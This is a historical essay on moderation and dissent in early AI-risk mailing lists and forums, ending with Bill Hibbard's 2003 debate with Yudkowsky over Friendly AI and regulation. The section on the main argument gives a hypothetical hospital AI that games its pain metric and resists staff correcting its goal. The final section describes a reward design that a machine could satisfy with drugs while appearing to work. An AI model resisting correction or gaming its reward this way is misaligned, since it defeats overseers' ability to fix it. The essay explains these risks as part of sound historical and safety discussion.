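# Moderation, Banning and Dissent in Early AI Risk Forums, and What Became of the Critics' Ideas

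## The forums, the main argument and the ways a forum can exclude an idea

From the early 1990s until well into the 2010s, people who worried about advanced artificial intelligence argued about it mostly on a few mailing lists and blogs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that the best of these discussions were in some respects well ahead of books and journals, but that the quality varied, "putting it mildly". Several people who ran the forums also defended positions of their own on them. The main one was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Critics who lost the right to post have tended to think a founder was protecting a doctrine, while moderators have tended to describe such decisions as routine moderation.

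### The forums

Most of the dates below come from two pages on the Timelines wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and *Timeline of the rationality community*.

| Forum | Start | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Extropians mailing list | 1991 or 1992 | Perry Metzger started it; it later belonged to the Extropy Institute, which closed in 2006 |
| Singularitarian mailing list | April 1999 | Yudkowsky |
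| SL4 ("Shock Level Four") mailing list | February 2000 | Yudkowsky |
| AGI list and Singularity list | 2004 | Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher |
| Overcoming Bias (blog) | November 2006 | Robin Hanson, an economist, with Yudkowsky as a leading co-author until 2009 |
| LessWrong (group blog and forum) | February 2009 | Yudkowsky in effect; since 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka |
| AI Alignment Forum | 2018 | The LessWrong team |

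The Extropians were optimistic, mostly libertarian transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. AI was one of many subjects on their list, which also covered cryonics and private law. SL4 split off from it to discuss superintelligent AI and other subjects that Yudkowsky thought too strange for most futurists. It had around 200 readers in September 2002. The "AGI" in the name of Goertzel's list stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle any intellectual task rather than just one.

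The same people were active in several of these forums, so a quarrel on one list could follow a person to the next. *A double feature on the Extropians* names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson among the prominent members of that circle, and Timelines reproduces an early list of 21 contributors to Overcoming Bias that includes all three. Goertzel, whose lists gave dissenters somewhere else to go, was also director of research at the Singularity Institute from 2007 to 2010.

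Formal ownership doesn't reliably show who controls a forum. In 2010 the programmer Wei Dai, in *everything-list and the Singularity*, described LessWrong as sponsored by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, and effectively "owned" by Yudkowsky. Control matters because whoever holds a community's infrastructure decides who may moderate and how. The law professor James Grimmelmann points out in *The Virtues of Moderation* (2015) that this person has "unappealable control" over the rules in the community's software.

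Critics who left LessWrong to start another list lost more than they would have by leaving an ordinary hobby forum, because standing on the site was one of the few ways into paid work on AI risk. In a review of its work in 2009, which Timelines quotes, the Singularity Institute (SIAI) called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many of its visiting fellows had first found the organisation there.

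### The main argument

Most of the critics were attacking some part of a single view, that a self-improving AI pursuing a fixed goal will be dangerous unless someone specifies that goal correctly in advance. This was the dominant framing in these forums, though not in AI research at large. Yudkowsky was its chief author, but its first step is older. Bostrom traces that step to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.

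1. **Self-improvement.** Designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that outdoes people at all such activities can therefore design a better machine than people can, and the better machine can do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky thought it could bring a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days, weeks or months.
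2. **Fixed goals.** The argument treats the machine as an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the agent then tries to make as large as possible. Such an agent has a reason to keep the function it has, because it scores any proposed change by its present function.
3. **The difficulty of specification.** What people care about is complicated, and much of it nobody has ever written down. If the function leaves something out, the agent gives it no weight, and will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain in whatever the function does count.

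The goal therefore has to be right before the machine becomes too capable for anyone to correct. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a superintelligent AI whose goals are reliably good for people.

Suppose a hospital gives a machine the goal of maximising the number of patient charts that record no pain. A weak machine does this by getting painkillers to patients on time. A far stronger one finds that keeping everyone unconscious, or editing the charts, raises the number further. The staff notice and decide to give it a better goal. The machine estimates that 1,000 charts will record no pain if it keeps its present goal, and 600 if the staff succeed. Its present goal favours the higher number, so it has a reason to stop them, although nobody gave it malice or an instinct for self-preservation.

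Yudkowsky at first held a different view. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), his April announcement of the Singularitarian list, he wrote that its members wanted to bring about the Singularity, the moment when greater-than-human intelligence arrives, "as fast as possible". According to Timelines, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The Institute's stated mission in 2000 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and a revision added the words "safe" and "stable" only in 2007.

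Yudkowsky ran the SL4 list, but that was not the only reason his view prevailed. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former subscriber recalls that the list spent much of its early life debating whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued at length that it would be dangerous, and the subscriber "was eventually convinced", while others never were. This is a convert's account, but it describes an open argument that one side was winning. By December 2009 the argument had reached the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, whose third edition mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky.

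Each step can be denied separately, and some denials weaken the argument more than others. In the exchange of blog posts later collected as Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues' *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson mainly disputed how fast machines would improve. If improvement is slow and spread across many firms, people have time to notice a bad goal and repair it, though the goal is still bad until they do. Other critics denied that a truly intelligent machine would hold to a fixed goal at all. If they are right, the hospital example fails at its first step. Others accepted the danger but disputed the remedy, holding for instance that a machine could learn human values instead of receiving them in a formula.

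### Exclusion and absorption

Exclusion here means keeping a person or an argument out of a forum through bans, deletion, hiding, topic rules or refusal of membership. Forums also discourage ideas in gentler ways, which are sometimes hard to distinguish from exclusion. The table lists these methods from mildest to strongest, with the record each leaves for later readers.

| Means | What happens | What a later reader can find |
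|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Nobody replies | The post, with no sign of whether anyone read it |
| Downvoting | Readers lower the post's score | The score, without the voters' reasons |
| Hiding | The software folds a post away, or holds it until a moderator approves it | A folded post; nothing of one that never gets approval |
| Closing a thread | A moderator stops further replies | Everything up to the closure |
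| Topic rule | A whole question is off limits, whoever raises it | The rule, but not the posts that people decided against writing |
| Deletion | A moderator removes a post | A gap, and perhaps quotations in other people's replies |
| Ban | A person can no longer post | The person's earlier posts, and often an announcement |
| Refusal of membership | A person never gets in | Usually nothing |

Ignoring or downvoting an argument does not by itself exclude it, since anyone can still read it. Downvoting becomes exclusion when a low score causes the software to hide a post or restrict its author. LessWrong's karma system, which keeps a running total of the votes on a user's writing, has done this in various ways. Closing a thread is a topic rule that applies to a single conversation.

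The order is rough, since a ban on one quarrelsome member may harm a debate less than a topic rule that stops everybody, including supporters. LessWrong had such a rule when it opened in 2009. Timelines mentions an early ban on discussing the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI. Refusal of membership comes last because a banned member has at least had a hearing. Grimmelmann himself sorts moderation by technique, into excluding, pricing, organising and norm-setting, and also separates open moderation from secret moderation. The second distinction may matter more for the history of an objection, because nobody can contest a removal they do not know about.

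Absorption is the adoption of a critic's point by the people it was aimed at, with or without credit. It can happen alongside exclusion, as when moderators ban a critic and take up the criticism two years later. A critic may also be allowed to post for a decade and be ignored. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of absorption, because two people working on the same problem can reach the same answer independently, or both may have got it from an older book. A good case needs dates showing that the critic made the point first, a change in what the other side wrote, and some sign that they had read the criticism.

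### Conduct, competence and content

A moderator may act against a critic because of how the critic behaves (conduct), because the critic seems unable to follow or make an argument (competence), or because of the view itself (content). One way to tell these apart is to ask what change would have made the objection acceptable. If the moderator would have allowed the same objection from a politer person, the ground was conduct. If the moderator would have welcomed a better-argued version, it was competence. If the moderator would not have allowed any version, it was content.

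Moderating spam and harassment raises few difficulties. Competence is a harder case because Yudkowsky openly made it a reason for moderating. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), an essay from LessWrong's first months, he argued that good communities die when they refuse to defend themselves, and he worried more about the "fool" than the vandal. He thought the worst case was a fool articulate enough that others felt obliged to respond, because such a person would come to dominate the conversation and the best members, who had other places to go, would leave. The problem is real, since attention is limited and a list that has to explain its premises again every month can't move on to anything else.

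But in the essay Yudkowsky also addressed the worry that readers might vote a comment down merely because they disagreed with it. He told them to trust themselves, guessing that "nine times out of ten" the comment really was bad. He offered no evidence for the figure, and it is least reliable where it matters most, in disputes over the community's central beliefs, because someone who finds an argument conclusive will think a person who keeps rejecting it is slow. Yudkowsky did say that he backed moderators who were on the other side from him, which counts against a simple charge of self-interest, but people could still honestly mistake a critic for a fool.

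LessWrong's users discussed these questions in December 2012, when Yudkowsky tried to write down the informal rules he had been applying, in *META: Deletion policy*. One commenter complained that nobody had defined "troll". Another replied that the word covered trolls, idiots, cranks and people who would not drop a pet topic, and that its breadth was an advantage. That definition mixes conduct with competence, and "crank" also judges people by the content of their ideas. A third commenter pointed out that most "mainstream skeptics" would call Yudkowsky a crank too. Dai reported that everything-list, a list he owned, had done well for a decade with no explicit policy beyond his blocking spam and the occasional stray post. Someone fairly answered that a private list differs from a public forum carrying an organisation's logo.

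The difficulty persisted after the change of management. When the moderator Raemon announced stricter rules in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), he wrote that LessWrong often treats issues as more "settled" than the rest of the internet does, so that members can move on to harder questions. The same rule applies to a newcomer who reopens a settled issue without knowing the earlier debate and to one who knows that debate well and thinks it reached the wrong conclusion.

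### What the archives can and cannot show

Archives can establish who raised an objection first, what the moderator wrote in reply, and sometimes that a later chronology is wrong. Timelines, for example, dates the launch of the Singularitarian list to 11 March 1999. The list's charter does give the date as "Sunday, March 11th", but Yudkowsky posted it on Monday 5 April and asked people to wait until 11 April, which was a Sunday. "March" in the charter is almost certainly a slip for "April", and Timelines copied it.

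There is much less evidence available for the earliest years. The first Extropians list was private, and nobody could forward a message from it without the writer's permission. In August 1996 a subscriber, Tim Freeman, concluded in *History/archive of list* that anything of value on it was "essentially lost". He had once asked why the list was secret, and someone who knew refused to tell him. Three years later Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Max More, the Extropy Institute's president, told him in *Re: Nextropians* (1999) to relax, because More had kept practically all of the material. More's own copy is little help to outsiders who want to check how the list treated its critics.

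The Extropians mailing list had a public archive by July 1996. According to *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list*, the surviving older archive contains about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people. A gap of about a year and a half separates it from the archive of the list's successor, extropy-chat.

Much of the argument took place outside the mailing lists. The Extropy Institute's conference page, *Support our future*, lists a 1997 panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or as a singularity, with Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and a 2001 panel on "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence" that included Yudkowsky. SL4's subscribers had a live chat room from February 2002. Yudkowsky announced it in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* and warned that moderation might apply there too. An objection that seems to disappear from a list may have continued in a chat room or in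 private email.

During the 2012 discussion, LessWrong users found that a deleted comment stayed visible on its author's own page. Messages that people drafted but decided not to send left no such trace, and this loss bears most directly on whether moderation silenced people. It is nearly as hard to tell why people left. Metzger, who had started the Extropians list and posted to it prolifically, stopped posting. In *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* (2001), More wrote that Metzger "went cold turkey" and, as far as he could tell, went off to make money. That may be right, but More was the head of the Institute, guessing why someone else had left its list.

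People's recollections fill some of these gaps, but they can be unreliable. The SL4 memoir looks back more than twenty years, and its author names several prominent people but admits to being unsure who was on the list. That author at least has no grudge, whereas many of the other accounts come from people who were banned or from the people who banned them, often years after the event. Where the original thread survives, it is better evidence of what was said. It shows much less about motive, because a moderator's message records only the reason the moderator gave.

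## List rules from the Extropians to SL4

Many Extropians believed that private organisations could supply law like any other service, with customers choosing among competing legal codes. In the early 1990s they tried this on their own mailing list. Tim May, a leading member of the related Cypherpunks list on cryptography and privacy, posted actively to the Extropians list for 19 months, until January 1994. In *Experiments on Mailing Lists* (1997), he traced the experiment to the legal theorists David Friedman and Bruce Benson and to Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

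### Privately produced law

Harvey Newstrom, an early subscriber, described the original plan in *Improving the list* (1999). Nobody was to be in charge. Each subscriber could join any group with its own rules, which the Extropians called a PPL ("privately produced law"). Subscribers who thought another poster was flooding the list with rubbish or attacking someone unfairly would complain to their own PPL, which would negotiate with that poster's PPL.

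Suppose Ann has agreed to a code that forbids insults and Bob to one that permits them. Bob calls Ann a fool. The people who run Ann's code ask for an apology, and the people who run Bob's answer that he has broken no rule he agreed to. In the theory, rival agencies settle such conflicts because fighting is expensive, but on a mailing list Bob's side loses nothing by refusing. May complained that the judges had "little or no incentive" to be rational. He founded a justice system with himself as the only member, which the list's rules did not forbid, so no other code could bind him.

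Newstrom tried something similar. As the list's first paid member, he announced that he was forming a PPL, but the Extropy Institute, which ran the list, would not set it up. He told the Institute either to do so or to stop sending a welcome message promising that anyone could form one. By his own account, he was "quite a jerk about it" and did not really want a PPL. Most other subscribers didn't want one either, but they were equally opposed to living under somebody else's. The Institute finally declared itself the "default" PPL for everyone else and ruled that new PPLs needed the approval of existing ones. Newstrom could remember only one other forming.

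May and Newstrom disagree about whether a subscriber could simply start a code. Both could be right if the Institute closed the loophole after May had used it. That is plausible, since the list seems to have begun charging around the time May left, and Newstrom was a paying member. Either way, the Extropians ended up with an owner who held a veto, which they had set out to avoid.

In daily use, the system looked much like ordinary moderation described in legal terms. Ray Cromwell, who worked on the list's software, explained it in a message that May quoted and answered in *Extropians Justice* (1994). A subscriber who felt insulted could "press charges". If there was evidence, the offender usually got a warning, and after three warnings was barred from posting for 24 to 72 hours. Cromwell said the managers had needed a system like this because the list was averaging 150 to 300 messages a day,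 most of them from a handful of people.

May thought the code had caused dozens of quarrels, because people could file charges and countercharges and then dispute the judgment. Extropians also liked to settle factual disputes with a bet, but in May's experience the bets mostly turned into arguments about the terms, the judging and who would hold the money. He could recall one fairly successful bet, which involved Hanson. Cromwell conceded that the code had caused quarrels but said the list had since settled down.

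### Filters, reputations and fees

The list's software also let subscribers filter out people who annoyed them. With the commands "::exclude" and "::include", they could tell the server not to send them messages from a named person, or to send only certain threads. In late 1993 a member of the Cypherpunks list reported that two Extropians excluded everything, then included only the few authors and threads they wanted. Eric replied in *Banning any subscriber* that the software stored only instructions about what to send, not readers' judgments of who was worth reading.

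A reader's filter is gentler on a critic than a ban, since other readers can still see the critic's posts. But it gives the critic no decision to appeal, and a critic who gets no replies can't tell whether readers have filtered out the posts or read them and found them dull.

The list also had a reputation market, where subscribers traded shares in people, topics and claims about the future. The currency was called the "thorne" after the programmer who got most of the code running. May used his first allotment to push up the price of shares in himself. He then paid $15 for the thornes of a subscriber who had no use for them, and bought more shares. When he left, he had the largest portfolio on the list, which he took as proof that the prices had little to do with anyone's standing.

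Cromwell attributed the later calm to the list's "commercialization" and the departure of its "big players". He and Harry Hawk, who managed the list, hoped that better software for "personal justice" would solve the remaining problems. A Cypherpunks subscriber named Nathan, replying in *Extropian Justice* (1994), suspected that the subscription fee had done more than any software to calm the list. He joked that he would expect very few debates about fairness on a list costing $10,000 a year. Friends who had stayed on the list told May that traffic fell so low that it became much less interesting to read. A fee applies regardless of people's opinions, but it can reduce debate as much as a series of bans, and it leaves no record of the people it kept away.

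### The removal of James Donald

The managers expelled at least one subscriber in this period, James Donald. Cromwell wrote that Donald had forged the headers of a message so that it appeared to come from Perry Metzger, the list's founder, and that the managers removed him for this "and for no other reason". Under the pay-for-use software, a forged message deducted credits from the victim's account and could use up the victim's daily posting quota. May remembered seeing the forgery and being surprised by it, but he could not say who was responsible. Since May left in January 1994, the forgery probably happened by then.

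By this account, Donald was removed for his conduct, and there is no mention of his opinions on AI or anything else. But the account is the management's, and Donald's side is missing. Cromwell also called the forgery the "final act" that led to the removal, which implies earlier trouble and is slightly at odds with "no other reason".

### From private law to a complaints procedure

By April 1997, the list administrator acted as judge under the private legal code, and an adjudicator heard appeals. Mike C. (1997), in *Meta*, reminded subscribers that the rules forbade fighting. They also forbade replying publicly to an attack to defend one's honour or set the record straight, which counted as a new offence. This could be hard on critics who had been misrepresented.

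The same message described the list as a place for new information and techniques, "not as a forum for debating the basics". Its examples of basic questions were socialised medicine and dying a natural death at sixty. Anyone who argued for either could expect to be refuted and then ignored. The idea behind SL4's best-known rule was therefore circulating almost three years before SL4 existed, although the only penalty at that point was being ignored.

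In August 1998 the Institute adopted a new, shorter set of rules. The list had dropped its fee about three years earlier, and many subscribers no longer knew one another. Greg Burch, an attorney and a director of the Institute, set out the procedure in *META* (1998).

1. Any subscriber, or any two members of the Institute's board, could complain about something that a subscriber had posted. The complaint had to identify the message and certify that the complainant had tried in good faith to settle the matter off the list.
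2. The Institute would write privately to the people involved and try to resolve the dispute.
3. If it upheld the complaint, it removed the offender from the list. Otherwise it told the complainant that it would take no action.
4. The losing side could appeal to a panel of Institute members who were neither directors nor officers. The panel's decision was final.

The procedure gave critics some protection. A complainant had to point to a particular message, which makes it harder to remove someone for being generally tiresome. People other than the original judges heard the appeal. The rules concerned manners and put no subject off limits. But the Institute chose the panel and warned that it might not manage to convene one. It also kept the right to remove anyone at any time without notice, and told subscribers they could not insist on the procedure. Removal was the only penalty, whereas the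 older code had warnings and short suspensions, and that may have made the officers reluctant to impose it.

The best-known intervention of the following years restricted a topic rather than a person. In the spring of 1999 an argument about guns took over the list. On 28 May Yudkowsky wrote that he had been deleting all of it, and proposed banning discussion of guns and politics, except for brief announcements of bad laws. In June Max More, the Institute's president, said that Burch would issue a ruling and could suspend anyone who ignored it. The result was a moratorium on the subject that applied equally to both sides.

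Yudkowsky welcomed the ruling and wanted it to set a precedent. He wrote that transhumanist ideas were becoming better known and that the list was attracting people who did not know the core concepts. He asked for a "definite (and enforced) limit on non-novel argument about the fundamentals". He fully supported explaining the basics to novices, but not arguing with them about those basics.

The Institute did not go that far. In November 2001 a subscriber, Jeff Davis, complained that its officers were letting people insult each other without consequence. E. Shaun Russell, the Institute's operations officer, defended the policy in *List Rules Part 1* (Russell, 2001). He was unhappy about the recent personal attacks but thought that a "spontaneous order of sorts" had always put things right, and that most subscribers wanted the officers not to intervene except in extreme cases such as the gun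 debate. He would refer any serious problem to More, who would decide with Burch and the board. He did not mention mediation or an appeal panel, so the 1998 procedure may already have fallen out of use.

Davis answered within hours. He doubted that there was any such consensus and asked for a formal poll. He mentioned Paul Hughes, who had left the list and reported that his friends saw the Extropians as "a bunch of fascists". Davis wondered how many others had "come and gone, invisibly". One named case is thin evidence, but the point matters for any comparison between strict and lenient forums, because light moderation drives people away too. Those who leave are probably the ones who least like a fight, and some of them will have had objections worth hearing. Davis proposed the mild step of returning an offending post to its writer and recommending a redraft, which would have let every objection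 through in a politer form.

### The Singularitarian list

Yudkowsky had already set up a very different list, the Singularitarian list, which he announced in April 1999. In the announcement, he reported three recurring complaints about the Extropians: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He wanted to attract AI researchers, science-fiction authors and "Internet tycoons", who would not put up with much. His "nightmare scenario" was a crowd of enthusiasts who would "argue with every post on ideological grounds" until the serious members left.

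He therefore approved every member himself. Applicants sent him a proposed first post, or some other sign that they were worth admitting. He said the standards were not "fair" and would follow supply and demand, so a millionaire with a passing interest could get in more easily than a poor enthusiast. Members could then post without prior approval, but he would remove anyone who could not spell properly, "reason properly" or stay on topic. The reasoning requirement was a test of competence, and the charter provided no appeal against his judgment of it.

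The charter also capped the length of arguments. A member could post an article, somebody could respond, and the author could reply. After that, anyone who wanted to continue had to move to the Extropians list or wait at least a week and write a counter-article of equal quality. Members who wanted to know who had won could call a vote. The cap gave the author of an article the last word, a small but regular advantage over anyone who objected. Members could also post objections to errors of logic or fact, as long as they did not become boring about it.

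The rules banned discussion of philosophy, ethics and morality, whether a future is desirable in principle, and anything that did not bear on an immediate choice. A member could briefly cite an ethical principle, but only against a specific proposal for immediate action. The list's declared purpose was to hurry towards superintelligence. Under these rules, members could argue that a particular project would do harm next year, but not that nobody should be hurrying towards superintelligence at all.

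Yudkowsky called the excluded questions "entirely legitimate" and referred them to the Extropians list, which had a public archive and where he posted himself. Objectors could still make their case there, but the people with money and skills whom he hoped to bring together would not come across arguments against their shared aim unless they went looking for them. Members of his own list were also not supposed to quote its posts, or even discuss the ideas with friends, unless the writer had marked them as public, so critics elsewhere would have had trouble finding out what they were criticising. The charter did make one unusual exception, allowing members to argue normally about any Singularity topic too sensitive for public discussion.

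This arrangement depended on the Extropians remaining willing to host such arguments. Two months later Yudkowsky asked them to enforce a limit on arguments about fundamentals. If they had agreed, some of the displaced questions might have had no forum. But the list stayed open, and *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list* now covers about 256,000 messages from it and its successor over some 20 years.

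A strict reading of the charter would also have excluded the position Yudkowsky later became known for. Whether a superintelligence would share human morality is a philosophical question, and in 1999 it did not look like an immediate choice. Within about four years, he had come to think that the outcome depended on the answer.

### SL4 and its snipers

SL4 opened in February 2000. Subscribers could argue about morality and about whether a superintelligence would have any, but Yudkowsky restricted the level of discussion. In February 2002, he described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with advanced topics usually preferred to "rehashing the basics".

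The list's posting rules turned this preference into policy. A moderator might courteously refer a poster to the archives or another list if subscribers had discussed the topic before or the poster ought to know it already. Newcomers were to read the list for a week, or go through some archived messages, before posting. The rules also banned one-line replies and asked for correct spelling and punctuation, on the grounds that if a writer spent one minute to save each of about 200 readers two seconds, the readers would save more than six and a half minutes in total.

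The moderators were called "list snipers" and could close a thread. The name came from a complaint by a subscriber, Mike Deering, that he expected a moderator to be more like a sheepdog herding stray members than a sniper picking off the fringe. The list adopted his complaint as a description of its philosophy. The rules gave the belief that flying saucers had planted humans on Earth as an example of a view that would probably get a newcomer removed after one post.

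In April 2002 Yudkowsky showed the Extropians an example of this moderation. He quoted a message from "a certain mailing list that shall go unnamed", almost certainly SL4, where a moderator had stepped in as soon as a thread looked likely to become political. The moderator labelled each passage of the message as written either in that role or in a private capacity. As moderator, the writer reminded everyone that political issues were off topic unless they had direct futuristic content. In a private capacity, the writer argued that politics is mostly a sport with teams, and that people who wanted to affect the future had better uses for their effort. The writer ended, again as moderator, by asking members not to cheer for their team on the list.

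Separating the two roles was good practice because it let readers tell a rule from an opinion. But the opinion was a contestable claim about what matters for the future, and a subscriber who thought politics would decide how superintelligence turned out could hardly defend that view without breaking the rule. Yudkowsky defended moderation in general by arguing that "irrelevant crap" eventually drives away the people worth reading. He made the same case at greater length in a 2009 essay.

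Beginners could go to SL4's chat room instead of the list. Around 2004, its web page described the room as much less formal than the list and "sometimes newbie-friendly". A dozen or more people were usually there. The page jokingly warned that whoever answered a question might have wandered in from another room and think the Singularity was a kind of fish.

### Which objections count as basic

A list about AI loses nothing by banning talk of flying saucers. It is harder to say how the rule against rehashing would affect objections to the dominant framing. The table shows how the wording of the 1999 charter and of SL4's rules would apply to five such objections, though how a moderator would have decided is a matter of judgment.

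| Objection | Singularitarian charter, 1999 | SL4's rule on the basics |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should want a superintelligence | Excluded, as a question about what is desirable in principle | Probably caught, as an old question |
| A truly intelligent machine would be moral | Excluded, as philosophy | Caught once the list had debated it |
| Self-improvement will be slow | Excluded unless it affected an immediate choice | Safe with new evidence, doubtful without |
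| A mind need not have a fixed utility function | Allowed only in discussing a specific project | Doubtful, since a moderator might think the answer well known |
| A machine could learn human values | Allowed as part of a project proposal | Safe, at least the first time |

The rule affects supporters and critics differently even when a moderator applies it fairly. Someone who accepts that a machine will keep its original goal can rely on that premise in every message without discussing it, but someone who rejects it has to bring it up and so return to the basics. Fundamental objections are therefore more likely to break the rule than disputes over detail.

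How critics were received also depended on when they joined. In SL4's first few years, subscribers were still debating whether AGI would be dangerous by default. Someone who joined in 2005 and doubted it could expect to be referred to the archives. That is reasonable if the archives contain a good answer, but if the earlier debate ended because the doubters got tired, the question was never really settled.

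The wording of SL4's rule leaves it unclear whether a new argument for an old conclusion is a rehash. In 1999 Yudkowsky had asked the Extropians to limit "non-novel argument", which would still allow new arguments for old conclusions. SL4's test was whether the list had discussed something before, and a moderator could easily apply that to the conclusion rather than the argument.

In August 2005, Marc Geddes sent SL4 a parting message, *Geddes's final hurrah* (Geddes, 2005), that defended the familiar view that sufficient intelligence brings morality with it. The most interesting of its several arguments starts from the fact that no mind has unlimited time or memory. A mind therefore cannot try every line of reasoning and must use heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which lines look promising. Geddes argued that heuristics are value judgments, as when a mathematician prefers an elegant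 proof. Harder problems have vastly more possible lines of reasoning, so they need more of these judgments. He concluded that past some level of intelligence, value judgments dominate, and intelligence becomes hard to tell apart from morality.

If this argument worked, it would refute the second step of the dominant framing, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be good. It fails because it uses "value" in two senses. A chess program ranks positions by rules of thumb and plays better as those rules improve, but this does not make it more moral. Other parts of the message are weaker, including one that derives the moral agency of particles from a theorem in quantum physics. Still, a reader has to follow the heuristics argument to see what is wrong with it, and if a sniper had recognised the conclusion and closed the thread, nobody would have had to do that work. The rule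 did not keep the message out of the archive.

### The decline of SL4

The rule does not seem to have prevented much repetition either. When former subscribers looked back in 2011, one thought repetition had been the worst thing about the list and complained of too little moderation. SL4 was less strict than people who knew only its rules tended to imagine. The rules were harsh in tone, and Yudkowsky did ban people, including the AI researcher Richard Loosemore in 2006, but a persistent poster could ordinarily, it seems, keep making the same point for a long time.

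By then the list was almost dead. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* dates the start of its decline to a couple of years after its launch, when many of the regulars moved to the chat room. Yudkowsky's interest had also faded. According to LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, he often expressed frustration that people on SL4 could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and when that failed he went largely quiet on the list. *My Recollection* gives a pupil's account of these lessons and says that Yudkowsky wrote a whole guide to the theorem after one exasperating exchange.

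Competition from the blogs is a simpler explanation for the list's end than moderation, though moderation may have put some people off. One participant remembered commenting on Overcoming Bias instead because it didn't require subscribing to a mailing list. In March 2011 a subscriber proposed formally closing SL4 and got a muted response. A second message put LessWrong's activity at roughly a thousand times SL4's. The subscriber waited for further discussion, saw only spam, and unsubscribed.

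## Bill Hibbard's objections, 2003 to 2012

On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, sent SL4 and the AGI list a message headed *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He attacked the Singularity Institute's published plan for Friendly AI, especially Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which Timelines dates to June 2001. SL4's rules might have allowed a moderator to close the thread for returning to the basics, but Yudkowsky answered point by point within six hours, and the two were still arguing in 2006.

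### The critique of May 2003

Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), the same text with later notes, begins with politics. Hibbard expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful machines and to give them their own values, which were profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. Researchers would have little say, since these owners could hire them or buy their ideas. He thought only a strong public movement, working through elected government and a regulator, could make the owners serve everyone. Yudkowsky had written in *Creating Friendly AI* that he expected any regulations from Congress to be "completely unworkable". He relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who he thought were most likely to handle the problem well.

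Hibbard also complained that the Institute's guidelines used words such as "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous standards for them, and that they defined friendliness through a study of human minds that only a superintelligence could carry out. Until then, the programmers would choose the machine's values, so a selfish owner could fully comply with the guidelines. Finally, he criticized the Institute for basing its model of intelligence on Bayesian reasoning. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards, and learns which actions bring more reward over time, was more fundamental.

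On 11 May, Hibbard proposed that an AI should start with simple measures of human happiness as its reward. He compared it to a baby, whose love for its mother begins with warmth, milk and smiles and grows richer as the baby learns more about her. The AI would likewise build a detailed model of what makes people happy in the long run, and its values would change as people's values changed.

Yudkowsky accepted some of the criticisms. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that a finished theory would have to specify how to teach the machine. He conceded nothing on politics. He wrote that "there is nothing to fight over" and that people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He reasoned that anyone who knew how to give a machine a chosen set of values could also give it values representative of humanity, and that anyone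 who didn't know how would lose control of it.

This argument works only if people with the necessary skill would never use it selfishly. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that they would use it selfishly, and thought that anyone so capable would also understand how to cooperate. Hibbard argued that such people might be working for somebody else. Yudkowsky replied that he was not for sale "at any price", but this answered the objection only in his own case.

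Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected all of them. They included the assumptions that AIs would arrive gradually and improve at roughly the same rate everywhere, and that government workers could tell whether a design was safe by looking at it. Hibbard denied holding several of them. Goertzel, who joined in on 23 May, thought the real division was between people who expected a fast takeoff and people who expected a slow one. Hibbard replied that he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, because a machine would need long experience to use its intelligence well. Regulators could do a good deal in ten years but would be too late if the takeoff lasted only days.

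### A draft law

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely. He said every supporter of regulation so far had failed this challenge. Hibbard admitted he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, and posted a draft three days later.

Under the draft, any machine that learned and could perform at least N operations a second would have to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts on human behaviour would train the software that recognised happiness in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard's guess for N was 10^15, which was 25 times the speed of the supercomputer centre he gave as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear. Harmless programs that needed more power could get an exemption. He suggested several means of enforcement:

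- a government project like the Manhattan Project, with a ban on private work or a system of licences for it
- inspectors inside each licensed design team, whom the designers would have to convince
- powerful chips that would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate
- treaties and an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy

The draft did what Yudkowsky had asked, although a single AI chip can now exceed Hibbard's threshold, and Hibbard conceded at the time that some project might reach human-level intelligence with far less computing power.

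Yudkowsky answered the same day that the rule would be lethal. In a passage that Hibbard quoted in his reply, he wrote that a machine could satisfy Hibbard's definition of happiness with a euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the design would appear to work until the machine was strong enough to replace people, so nobody would notice the mistake in time. He added that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement design, which he called "of course, invariably fatal". He treated the draft as a sample of what democracy would produce, and wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows".

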